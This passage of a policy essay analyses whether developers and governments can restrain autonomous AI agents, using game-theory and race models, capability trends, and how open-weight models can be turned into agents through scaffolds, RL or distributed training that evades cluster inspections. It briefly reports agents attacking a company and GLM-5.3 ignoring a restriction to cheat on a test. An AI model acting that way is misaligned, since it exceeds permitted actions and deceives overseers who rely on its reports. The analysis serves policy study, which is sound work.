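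Such a duty would be premature until someone has built a guardrail that works, and even a good one would raise many false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones would stop 99 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99 in every 100 blocked actions would be harmless, and staff who had to review them might soon start approving everything. A regulator could reduce the problem by applying the duty only to actions that are hard to reverse.

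The rule would also have to specify what happens after a block. An oracle can decline to answer, but an agent steering a ship can't just stop halfway through a turn. Bengio and colleagues say that agents need a cautious default for such cases, and a regulator would have to approve a different one for each kind of work.

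## Whether restraint survives competition

Every form of restraint gives up some ability that customers would pay for. If one developer holds back and its rivals do not, the rivals will still release agents and may take its customers. Whether restraint lasts depends on how much better agents are than the systems developers would build instead, and on how much of the possible harm each developer counts as its own loss.

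### Why agents might always win

The best-known argument that agents will outcompete tools is Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only computes, and a person carries out every action. Gwern argues that agents are better than tools at both acting and learning.

The argument about acting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person's decisions take up a share h of the time a process needs, speeding up the machine can never make the whole process more than 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system, so better software can at most double its speed. A rival that removes the overseer avoids this limit, and a company gains more from removing the person as the machine improves.

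Human involvement can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

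A less obvious argument for agents is that they can choose what to learn from, while a tool has to use the data it gets. Suppose a system must find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a material fails, to within a tenth of a degree. With random temperatures, it would need roughly 1,000 tests. If it picks each temperature to halve the remaining range, it needs about ten. Some tasks are almost impossible to learn without choosing the data. A robot arm that moves at random will practically never grip a cup, so a record of random movements contains no successes to learn from. AlphaGo began by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

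Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. An agent can do whatever a tool does, because it can choose to do nothing except answer. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that AI companies are making their models agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

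### Why the gap might be small

Gwern's proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool but doesn't account for what each costs. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. The proof also leaves out accidents, which a buyer has to pay for.

Much of the agency on Gwern's list is also harmless, because it doesn't require a system to prefer one outcome in the world over another. Examples include attention, which lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input, and automated searches for better training settings. Ordinary language models already use attention, and LawZero's Predictor could too. A developer could keep all of this kind of agency under any of the three forms of restraint, though a strict limit on RL might rule out some ways of training it.

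An agent's remaining advantage over a predictor is that it can learn from experiments in the world. AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Medicine and politics have neither, and an agent in those fields has to wait for results just as a person does, so a predictor may be at little disadvantage there.

Amdahl's law can also support restraint. If approvals take 1% of a job's time, removing them makes the job only about 1% faster. The share can stay that small if people approve only the steps that are hard to reverse. Trading firms let programs trade without approval but restrict the orders they can place. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" that would each do a bounded task, and argued that narrow systems would win economically even though agency has benefits. Gwern lists his report as the opposing view.

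### A game between two companies

A simple game shows how large the advantage of building agents must be before companies abandon restraint. Suppose two companies share a market worth 1, and each decides whether to build agents. If they make the same choice, each gets half. If only one builds agents, it gets (1+a)/2 and its rival gets (1−a)/2, so a measures the commercial advantage of agents. A catastrophe, which each company counts as a loss of L, occurs with probability p if one company builds agents and q if both do.

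If a company builds agents while its rival holds back, it gains a/2 in sales and adds pL in expected losses, so building is profitable if a/2 is greater than pL. If the rival is already building, the company still gains a/2 by building too, but it adds (q−p)L in expected losses, so building is profitable if a/2 is greater than (q−p)L.

If L is 5, p is 5% and q is 8%, building alone adds an expected loss of 0.25, and building when a rival also builds adds 0.15. The table shows each company's payoff at three values of a.

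| a | Neither builds | The only builder | The builder's restrained rival | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

At a = 0.2, restraint is each company's best choice whatever the other does. At a = 0.6, building is best whatever the other does, so both build and each gets 0.10, even though joint restraint would give each 0.50.

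At a = 0.4, a company's best choice is to do the same as its rival. If it expects the rival to hold back, it should hold back too, because that yields 0.50 rather than 0.45. If it expects the rival to build, it should build, because that yields 0.10 rather than 0.05. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do so, and at a = 0.45 that threshold rises to 75%. Trust can sustain restraint when the advantage is moderate, but not when a is above 0.5.

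Restraint is fragile here because the first company to build creates more of the danger than the second adds. Once one company has raised the risk to 5%, the other adds only three percentage points. If a single builder created all the risk (q = p), even the smallest advantage would be enough to make the second company follow.

### Policies that change the payoffs

Governments can lower a by creating demand for restrained systems. Suppose that at a = 0.6 a government reserves a fifth of the market for companies that don't build agents. A lone builder then gets 80% of the remaining 0.8, or 0.64. That is 0.14 more than under joint restraint, which no longer covers the expected loss of 0.25. If both companies built agents, they would split 0.8, and a company that dropped out would lose 0.04 in sales but save 0.15 in expected losses. Each company therefore does better by not building agents, whether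 or not the other builds them. Few governments buy a fifth of everything an AI company sells, but better non-agentic products would also lower a, and so would rules that let supervised agents do most of the work.

Liability raises L, the part of the damage that a company counts as its own. In the example, L is five times the value of the whole market, which is more than either company could pay. If each company could lose at most the value of the market, L would be 1, and building would be the best choice even at a = 0.2. Compulsory insurance could help, because the insurer would charge for risks that the company would otherwise ignore.

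Better containment and monitoring lower p and q, but this can also make building more attractive. If safety work halves both probabilities at a = 0.4, building alone adds an expected loss of only 0.125, and building becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. Each company then gets 0.30, which is better than the 0.10 from building under the old risks but worse than the 0.50 from holding back. Safety work is worth doing if both companies are going to build anyway, but it could tempt them to start if they were holding back.

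### The race model and what rivals know

A company can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting safety. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

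A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, where s is the teams' safety level and e is the enmity between them. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, so the cut also adds d/n to the overall risk of disaster. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en). Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with µ, which measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners.

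Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

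The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, which it wouldn't have if it knew no team's capability, including its own. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts safety unless it is far ahead of its closest rival. When enmity between teams is lower, making capabilities public can be slightly safer than each team knowing only its own, but it is still safest if no team knows any.

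In both models, a bigger prize for beating the rival makes restraint harder. Their results on information seem to conflict because they concern different kinds of information. In the two-company game at a = 0.4, a company holds back only if it knows enough about what its rival is doing, while the race concerns how far along the rival is. A company could prove that it doesn't train on long-term results without revealing how good its models are.

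In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now measure their own progress closely, and OpenAI wants a law requiring them all to publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has been more guarded. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The race model partly supports that secrecy, but Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements need.

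### How large the advantage is now

Nobody has measured what a developer would give up by restraining an AI system. That would require comparing an agent with an equally advanced system that had been deliberately restrained, and most published studies compare agents with older agents or with people. These studies still give a rough idea of the loss.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In a January update, METR (2026) put it at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and at 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range of about 3 to 12 hours. The horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If the horizon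 keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow about sevenfold in a year. A rule that limited agents to tasks worth an hour of human work would have given up little useful work in early 2025 but would give up a great deal now.

These tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire who doesn't yet know the project. Models do worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

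Agents also perform worse in ordinary work than on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, at the same reliability. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for unclear or impossible requests.

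Revenue shows how much customers want the leading models. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 he covers. But these totals include both chatbots and coding agents, so they can't show how much of the revenue depends on autonomy.

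The clearest evidence comes from AI research. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

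METR's study of Anthropic points to a similar figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the company's own index, its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that METR credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes the company roughly 1.6 times as fast. METR considers both estimates very uncertain. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, while METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain much of it. In informal polls, Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

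A ratio of 1.6 gives a rough value for a. If customers divided themselves in proportion to what each company could produce, the faster company would get 1.6/2.6 of the market, or about 62%, and a would be about 0.23. Restraint would survive in the two-company game at that value. But a research lead can compound, and if it grew by the same factor every year, a would be about 0.44 after two years and 0.61 after three. Restraint would at first be in each company's interest, then depend on trust, and finally collapse. Restraint may be harder to sustain in real markets, because many customers buy whichever product is best.

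This estimate assumes that the restrained company stops using AI in its research, which no form of restraint requires. METR's contacts at Anthropic said that research there advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work. A company that kept supervised agents would therefore lose much less.

Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, and somebody spends 20 minutes checking each result. When the agent fails, the person does the task by hand. The average human time is 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes. Requiring three two-minute approvals during each task would raise that by 5%, to 123 minutes. Now suppose the agent succeeds 99% of the time and needs only two minutes of checking. The average falls to under 4 minutes, and the same approvals would more than double it. Approvals add relatively little time while agents are unreliable,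 but Gwern's argument becomes stronger as agents improve.

Developers are planning for that improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Any company that lags behind its competitors is also at a disadvantage. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot with a single programming task, found that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

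Restraint that holds for a few years and then fails could leave the world worse off than no restraint. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if developers hold back agents while language models get better at planning, the first agents will have that planning ability from the start. The post suggests speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on language models, so that the first agents are weak. That would bring forward the danger that restraint is meant to avoid, but the warning is a good reason to ask how a restriction would end before imposing it.

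### When the rivals are states

A government can apply the same rule to every company in its territory, so that none gains an advantage over the others by building agents, but no authority can do this for states. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *AI race* notes that a race between governments could also make war between great powers more likely. And governments want agents for reasons that have little to do with sales. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to find enough people to oversee its drones, and how pressure to keep up operations was eroding human control over them.

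The usual argument against American restraint is that it would give China the lead. If the United States limited agents and China did not, Chinese companies could win customers abroad, speed up their own research and give their armed forces better cyber weapons. The United States would have less power to set rules for the technology and would still be exposed to any catastrophe that Chinese agents caused. Representative Lawler makes a version of this argument when he warns that a pause would leave the country with somebody else's AI. The argument is strongest for agents that work as intended, since those would give China a lead. It is also why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants authoritarian governments included where possible in the slowdown he proposed in September, according to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026).

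The reply to concerns about competition is that an agent nobody can control benefits no state. If China built a system that escaped its makers, China would gain nothing, and neither would the United States by building one first. In a small example from July, OpenAI's agents attacked a company whose services OpenAI was using, which brought OpenAI no benefit. A state also has more reason than a company to consider the full damage, because it can't go bankrupt and leave others to deal with it.

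The reply is correct about uncontrollable agents, but it isn't enough to stop a race. Every team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues already knows that a disaster is worth nothing to anyone, and the teams still cut safety because each hopes to win without one. Whether governments hold back depends on how likely they think a disaster is. In the two-player game with a = 0.6 and L = 5, suppose both governments believe the risk of disaster is 10% if one of them builds and 20% if both do. Building would then add 0.5 to each government's expected loss and bring a gain of only 0.3, so both would hold back. If they put the risks at 1% and 2%, building would add only 0.05 to the expected loss, and both would build.

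Restraint is hardest to justify if China will build agents whatever the United States does. American restraint then makes sense only if American agents would add a lot to the danger. If Chinese agents alone would bring most of the risk, the United States would give up its lead and be hardly any safer. But restraint could still be worth the lost lead if the chance of losing control grows with every laboratory that builds agents.

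## Whether open models let others add agency back

Companies and governments can restrict only the systems they control. A developer loses control of an open-weight model once it is released, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Even if the developer built the model only to answer questions, users could try to turn it into an agent.

### How a question-answerer becomes an agent

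The quickest way to add agency back is to put the model in a scaffold, a program that runs it in a loop. The model still only produces text, but the scaffold carries out each step it proposes. The scaffold also saves notes and shows them to the model later, which serves as a memory.

In the spring of 2023, two programs popularized the idea of running a language model in a loop to pursue a goal. Auto-GPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, and BabyAGI, by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, used OpenAI's models to split a goal into tasks and work through them. BabyAGI's first public version had fewer than 200 lines of code. Both programs often repeated themselves or strayed from the goal, and they rarely finished long tasks.

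Scaffolds are now standard free software. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment banking work, used three open scaffolds, OpenCode, Goose and OpenHands, and its users can swap the model or the scaffold by changing one setting. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a scaffold for ordinary Windows computers, designed for models with only 2 or 4 billion parameters. Running a large open model costs more, though not much. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, costs an average of $0.94 per task, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

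The slower way is to train the model further, usually with RL on tasks that a program can check. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter open model to fix software bugs on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). Each run took 21 to 50 hours, or 168 to 401 GPU-hours. If renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, a run would cost about $500 to $1,200, not counting the work of preparing the tasks.

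### What the loop adds and what training adds

A model without a scaffold can't edit a file, so it would score zero on any task that requires it. Some scaffold is therefore essential, but the choice of scaffold often makes little difference to the success rate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7%, and the task 32%. The scaffold had more effect on token use, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a similar pattern, with success rates differing by at most 8 percentage points and token use by a factor of up to 40.

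Other tests show much larger effects. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tried three scaffolds with five models on questions that require research and tools, and one model's accuracy varied by 28 points across scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which GPT-5 solved 46% of a set of programming tasks in a specialised scaffold and 12% in a general one. So a poor scaffold can leave much of a model's ability unused. This does little to stop people from adding agency back to open models, because good scaffolds are free. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools does nearly as well as an elaborate one.

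All these studies used models that had probably already learned to use tools, so they don't show what a loop would do for a model that had never learned to act. The closest evidence comes from *SWE-Dev* (2025), which trained an open 32-billion-parameter model on worked examples and with RL. The model solved about 7% of a standard set of programming tasks with the loop alone and 36.6% after the training.

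Training matters so much because errors compound over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from errors, it will finish a 30-step task about 4% of the time. If training raises that 90% to 98%, it will finish about 55% of the time. A loop lets the model take 30 steps, but it makes them more reliable only by helping the model notice and correct its mistakes.

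RL can still add a good deal to a recent model. In *SPROUT* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and raised its success rate from 62.7% to 84.3% on a hard set of programming tasks and from 49.4% to 64.0% on tasks in a computer terminal. When they tried a standard RL method on the same model and tasks, it scored 9.8 points lower than their own method on the first test and 24.7 points lower on the second, leaving the model worse at terminal tasks than before training. Adding agency this way therefore takes skill as well as GPUs, at least until someone publishes a better method, as these researchers did.

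The Chinese company Z.ai provided a larger-scale test in 2026, when it released GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 less than eight weeks later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the two share a base model and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Post-training includes more than RL, so the comparison doesn't show how much RL contributed, but it does show how quickly a developer can make an existing model much better at acting.

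### Which limits survive a download

Users of an open model can remove a limit on its autonomy or permissions if they object to it. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch how customers use it and cut off anyone who breaks the terms. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that no lab can enforce a guardrail once people have downloaded the weights. The limit still works for most businesses, which could lose databases or be sued, but not for criminals or for hobbyists who want to see what happens without it.

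Restrictions on RL last longer than restrictions on scaffolds, because the weights then lack the ability to act, and training a model is harder than downloading a scaffold. Judging by published runs, a small company could probably afford to train a small model. Computing would cost far more for the largest open models, and nobody has published the cost of turning a very capable pure predictor into a good agent, because the leading open models already come with agent training.

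The main weakness of restricting long-horizon RL is that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would still be on thousands of computers even if every developer stopped using the method tomorrow. Anyone who wanted an agent would use one of those models, and would have no reason to convert a new predictor until it knew so much more than they did that the conversion was worth the effort.

People who download a trained agent also get whatever behaviours its training produced. During a test, the security company Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably such models follow restrictions before giving them more autonomy.

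Releasing a non-agentic system such as Scientist AI would carry a different risk. Someone could turn it into an agent without further training by running it in a loop that always takes the step its Predictor rates most likely to succeed.

### How far behind open models are

If open models trail closed ones by long enough, the leading companies can keep the most capable agents out of circulation for a while by holding back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay by finding the first day a public closed model had reached each open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true delay could be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

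Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months before. Earlier in the year, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated that older open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

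The measured lag of open models also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, or similar ones, which raises scores without a matching rise in ability.

In METR's November figures, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If open models follow the same path with a delay of m months, the tasks they can do are shorter by a factor of 2^(m/3.6).

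| Estimate of the lag | Months behind | How many times shorter the tasks are |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model overall | 3 | 1.8 |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Private benchmarks, middle of the range | 9 | 5.7 |

When the best closed agent can do 20-hour tasks, an open agent three months behind can do tasks of about 11 hours, and one 6.5 months behind can do tasks of just under 6 hours. A rule that limited closed agents to one-hour tasks would then leave freely available agents able to do longer tasks than the regulated ones.

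The table assumes that a lag on a benchmark index is also a lag in time horizon. Mozilla has estimated the time-horizon lag directly from METR's data. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the result as about 4.4 months, which is within the range of the other estimates and supports the assumption. Mozilla also calculated that open models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5, so open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if closed models' horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's newer figures suggest, open models are slowly falling further behind. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy.

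### Whether followers would slow down too

Some of the progress in open models comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger, closed one. This is cheaper than having the model discover the same skills by trial and error. If developers of open models depend on distillation, restraint at the leading companies would slow them too.

If the leaders stopped, how much followers slowed down would depend on the share of their progress that comes from the leaders. Suppose a follower is six months behind and normally keeps pace. If a third of its progress came from the leaders, it would take nine months to catch up after they stopped. If four-fifths came from them, it would take 30 months.

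Nobody has measured that share, but outsiders who commented soon after Kimi K3's release think distillation was the smaller part. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls distillation from Anthropic's Claude "clearly part of the story" but nowhere near all of it. The Decoder quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who thinks distillation alone can't explain the results, and Dylan Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, who credits Moonshot's own research on RL, architecture and data.

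Chinese companies were already using RL to train agents on a large scale before that. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder on long programming tasks in 20,000 simulated environments at once, according to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). In *Kimi K3*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes the model as the result of scaling up known ingredients, including tools and training environments. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot is closer to the leaders in post-training than in pretraining. If so, followers are strongest in post-training, the stage that produces most agency, and restraint there would slow them least.

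Followers can also learn from open models. SWE-Dev, for example, used records of DeepSeek-V3 working on programming tasks. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped selling agents, followers would lose a source of new and better examples but would still have those that open agents can produce.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes a stronger case that followers depend on the leaders. It puts China's best models six and a half months behind America's and American computing power at about 16 times China's, and argues that China couldn't keep up without American help. But to the extent that this help consists of chips, it would continue even if American companies stopped training agents. A government that wanted followers to slow down would also have to change its policy on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

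Open developers may find it hard to copy RL that trains a model continuously on feedback from its users. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed companies could pull ahead this way. People who run a downloaded model at home send its developer no such feedback. If the leading companies gave up this kind of RL, open developers would probably not replace it quickly, so a restriction on it would be harder for them to undo than one on RL for programming.

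### Training without a large cluster

Some proposals for controlling AI assume that training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, where inspectors can find them. Reinforcement learning weakens that assumption because much of its computation goes into generating attempts at tasks, which separate sites can do with little communication between them.

In 2025 Prime Intellect, an American company that builds tools for distributed training, trained the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 with the help of volunteers around the world. The volunteers downloaded the current version of the model, had it attempt mathematics and programming problems, and sent back the results. A central group of machines checked the results, updated the model and sent out the new version. Slow connections mattered little because volunteers could keep working with a slightly old copy while the next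 one arrived. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 64 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under nine minutes.

INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on the open model it started from, which had already been through a good deal of RL. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, on 512 GPUs in a single cluster, which suggests that one site is still more convenient for anyone who can get it. Larger models are also harder to distribute. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so sending each new version would take almost three and a half hours on the same connection, and every site would need enough memory to hold the model.

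Even so, a run could be large enough to matter without using a large site. An RL run on a 100-billion-parameter model with a trillion tokens of attempts takes about 8 × 10²³ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 770 chips could finish in a month, spread across 97 sites of eight chips each. A register of data centres with more than 10,000 chips would miss all of these sites. Inspectors would have to track chips rather than buildings, or find the central machines that collect the results. A private group with rented machines is harder to find than a project that recruits volunteers in public.

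Pretraining is harder to spread out because the machines have to exchange far more data. Controls on large clusters therefore do more to limit who can build a new, more knowledgeable model than who can train an existing one to act.

### China's draft export controls

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so China's policy affects how far agents spread more than anyone else's does. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of exports they prohibit or restrict.

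ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies would need a licence to export the weights or private core technology of a model that exceeds 10²⁶ training operations, exceeds 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the rule more narrowly, as applying to models trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs reach about a fifth of the training threshold. Four Chinese models since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, exceed the parameter threshold.

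China's draft export controls on AI technology have a wide exemption for open source. Technology already public through open releases or academic papers would fall outside the controls, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Exports involving open-source development would receive automatic licences and could proceed once the company registered. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft also distinguishes between transferring a technology and giving foreigners access to a service that uses it.

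As written, the draft would do little to restrict access to open agents. Its main thresholds are based on size, computation and rank, so a smaller model with heavy agent training could fall below them unless it also reached a top ten. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft prohibits the export of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. But that rule depends on whom an agent works for, and it would apply equally to an agent that asked permission for every step.

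ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. Registration became compulsory immediately, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to capture open releases. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days later, on 4 November. The draft does give Beijing a record of who exports what, and a licensing system it could tighten if it came to see open agents as a danger. The commerce ministry already lists keeping AI under human control among its aims.

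### Limits on releases, hosts and further training

A government that wanted to stop the spread of agents could ban companies from releasing the weights of capable ones, or require a delay. The delay would be only as long as the least cautious country allowed. Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an American ban on releases would not change the best open model. If China alone stopped, the best new releases might come from American companies, and the lag would grow to about six months. If both stopped, the lag would grow by a month every month, unless smaller countries or thieves released newer models.

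For the largest models, hosting services are a more practical target for regulation, because few people can run those models at home. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that Mozilla lists 64 or more for its own setup. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below the leader. Most users of the largest models therefore rent access from a company that could check who they are, keep logs, limit what their agents can reach and respond to complaints. These measures would restore some of the permission limits that downloading a model removes.

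Such duties would become less effective as small models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the leading ones within a year, as its *Open-weight models* page records. Customers could also move to hosts in other countries. And a host can't easily tell a dangerous agent from a useful one by its traffic, since both send thousands of requests in a loop.

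Developers could also try to train models so that further training fails or costs much more. For narrow, dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, a developer can start by leaving the subject out of the training data. The ability to act is much harder to leave out, because it draws on planning, programming and understanding instructions, which users also want in a model that only answers questions. Someone converting the model could also train it on ordinary tasks such as fixing bugs, and a model that resisted that training would be useless to the many companies that adapt open models for honest work. Such resistance might make conversion more expensive, but a regulator shouldn't rely on it to prevent conversion.

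### The case for openness

Keeping weights closed also has drawbacks. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the digital bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to closed ones that were capable enough. Research on goal-directedness also depends on openness. Alparslan and colleagues could trace one model's reasoning through 16 stages of training only because its developers had published every stage.

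Supporters add that the predicted disasters have not arrived. In the autumn, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can build complete cyberattacks by itself, had leaked in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level and little seemed to have changed in the month after its release. Weeks later, a wave of critical software flaws emerged that some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept his view but admitted he was nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word.

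Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has a commercial interest, takes the opposite position. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, though they accept that defenders benefit too. A few months is a short time to settle the argument, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and investigators often can't trace an attack to a particular model.

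Both sides are mostly arguing about misuse, where a defender with an open model can offset an attacker with the same one. This is less reassuring if the concern is an agent that pursues goals nobody gave it. When more people run copies of a model, there are more chances for one to escape control, and many of those people would never test for that risk.

### Defences that assume agents will spread

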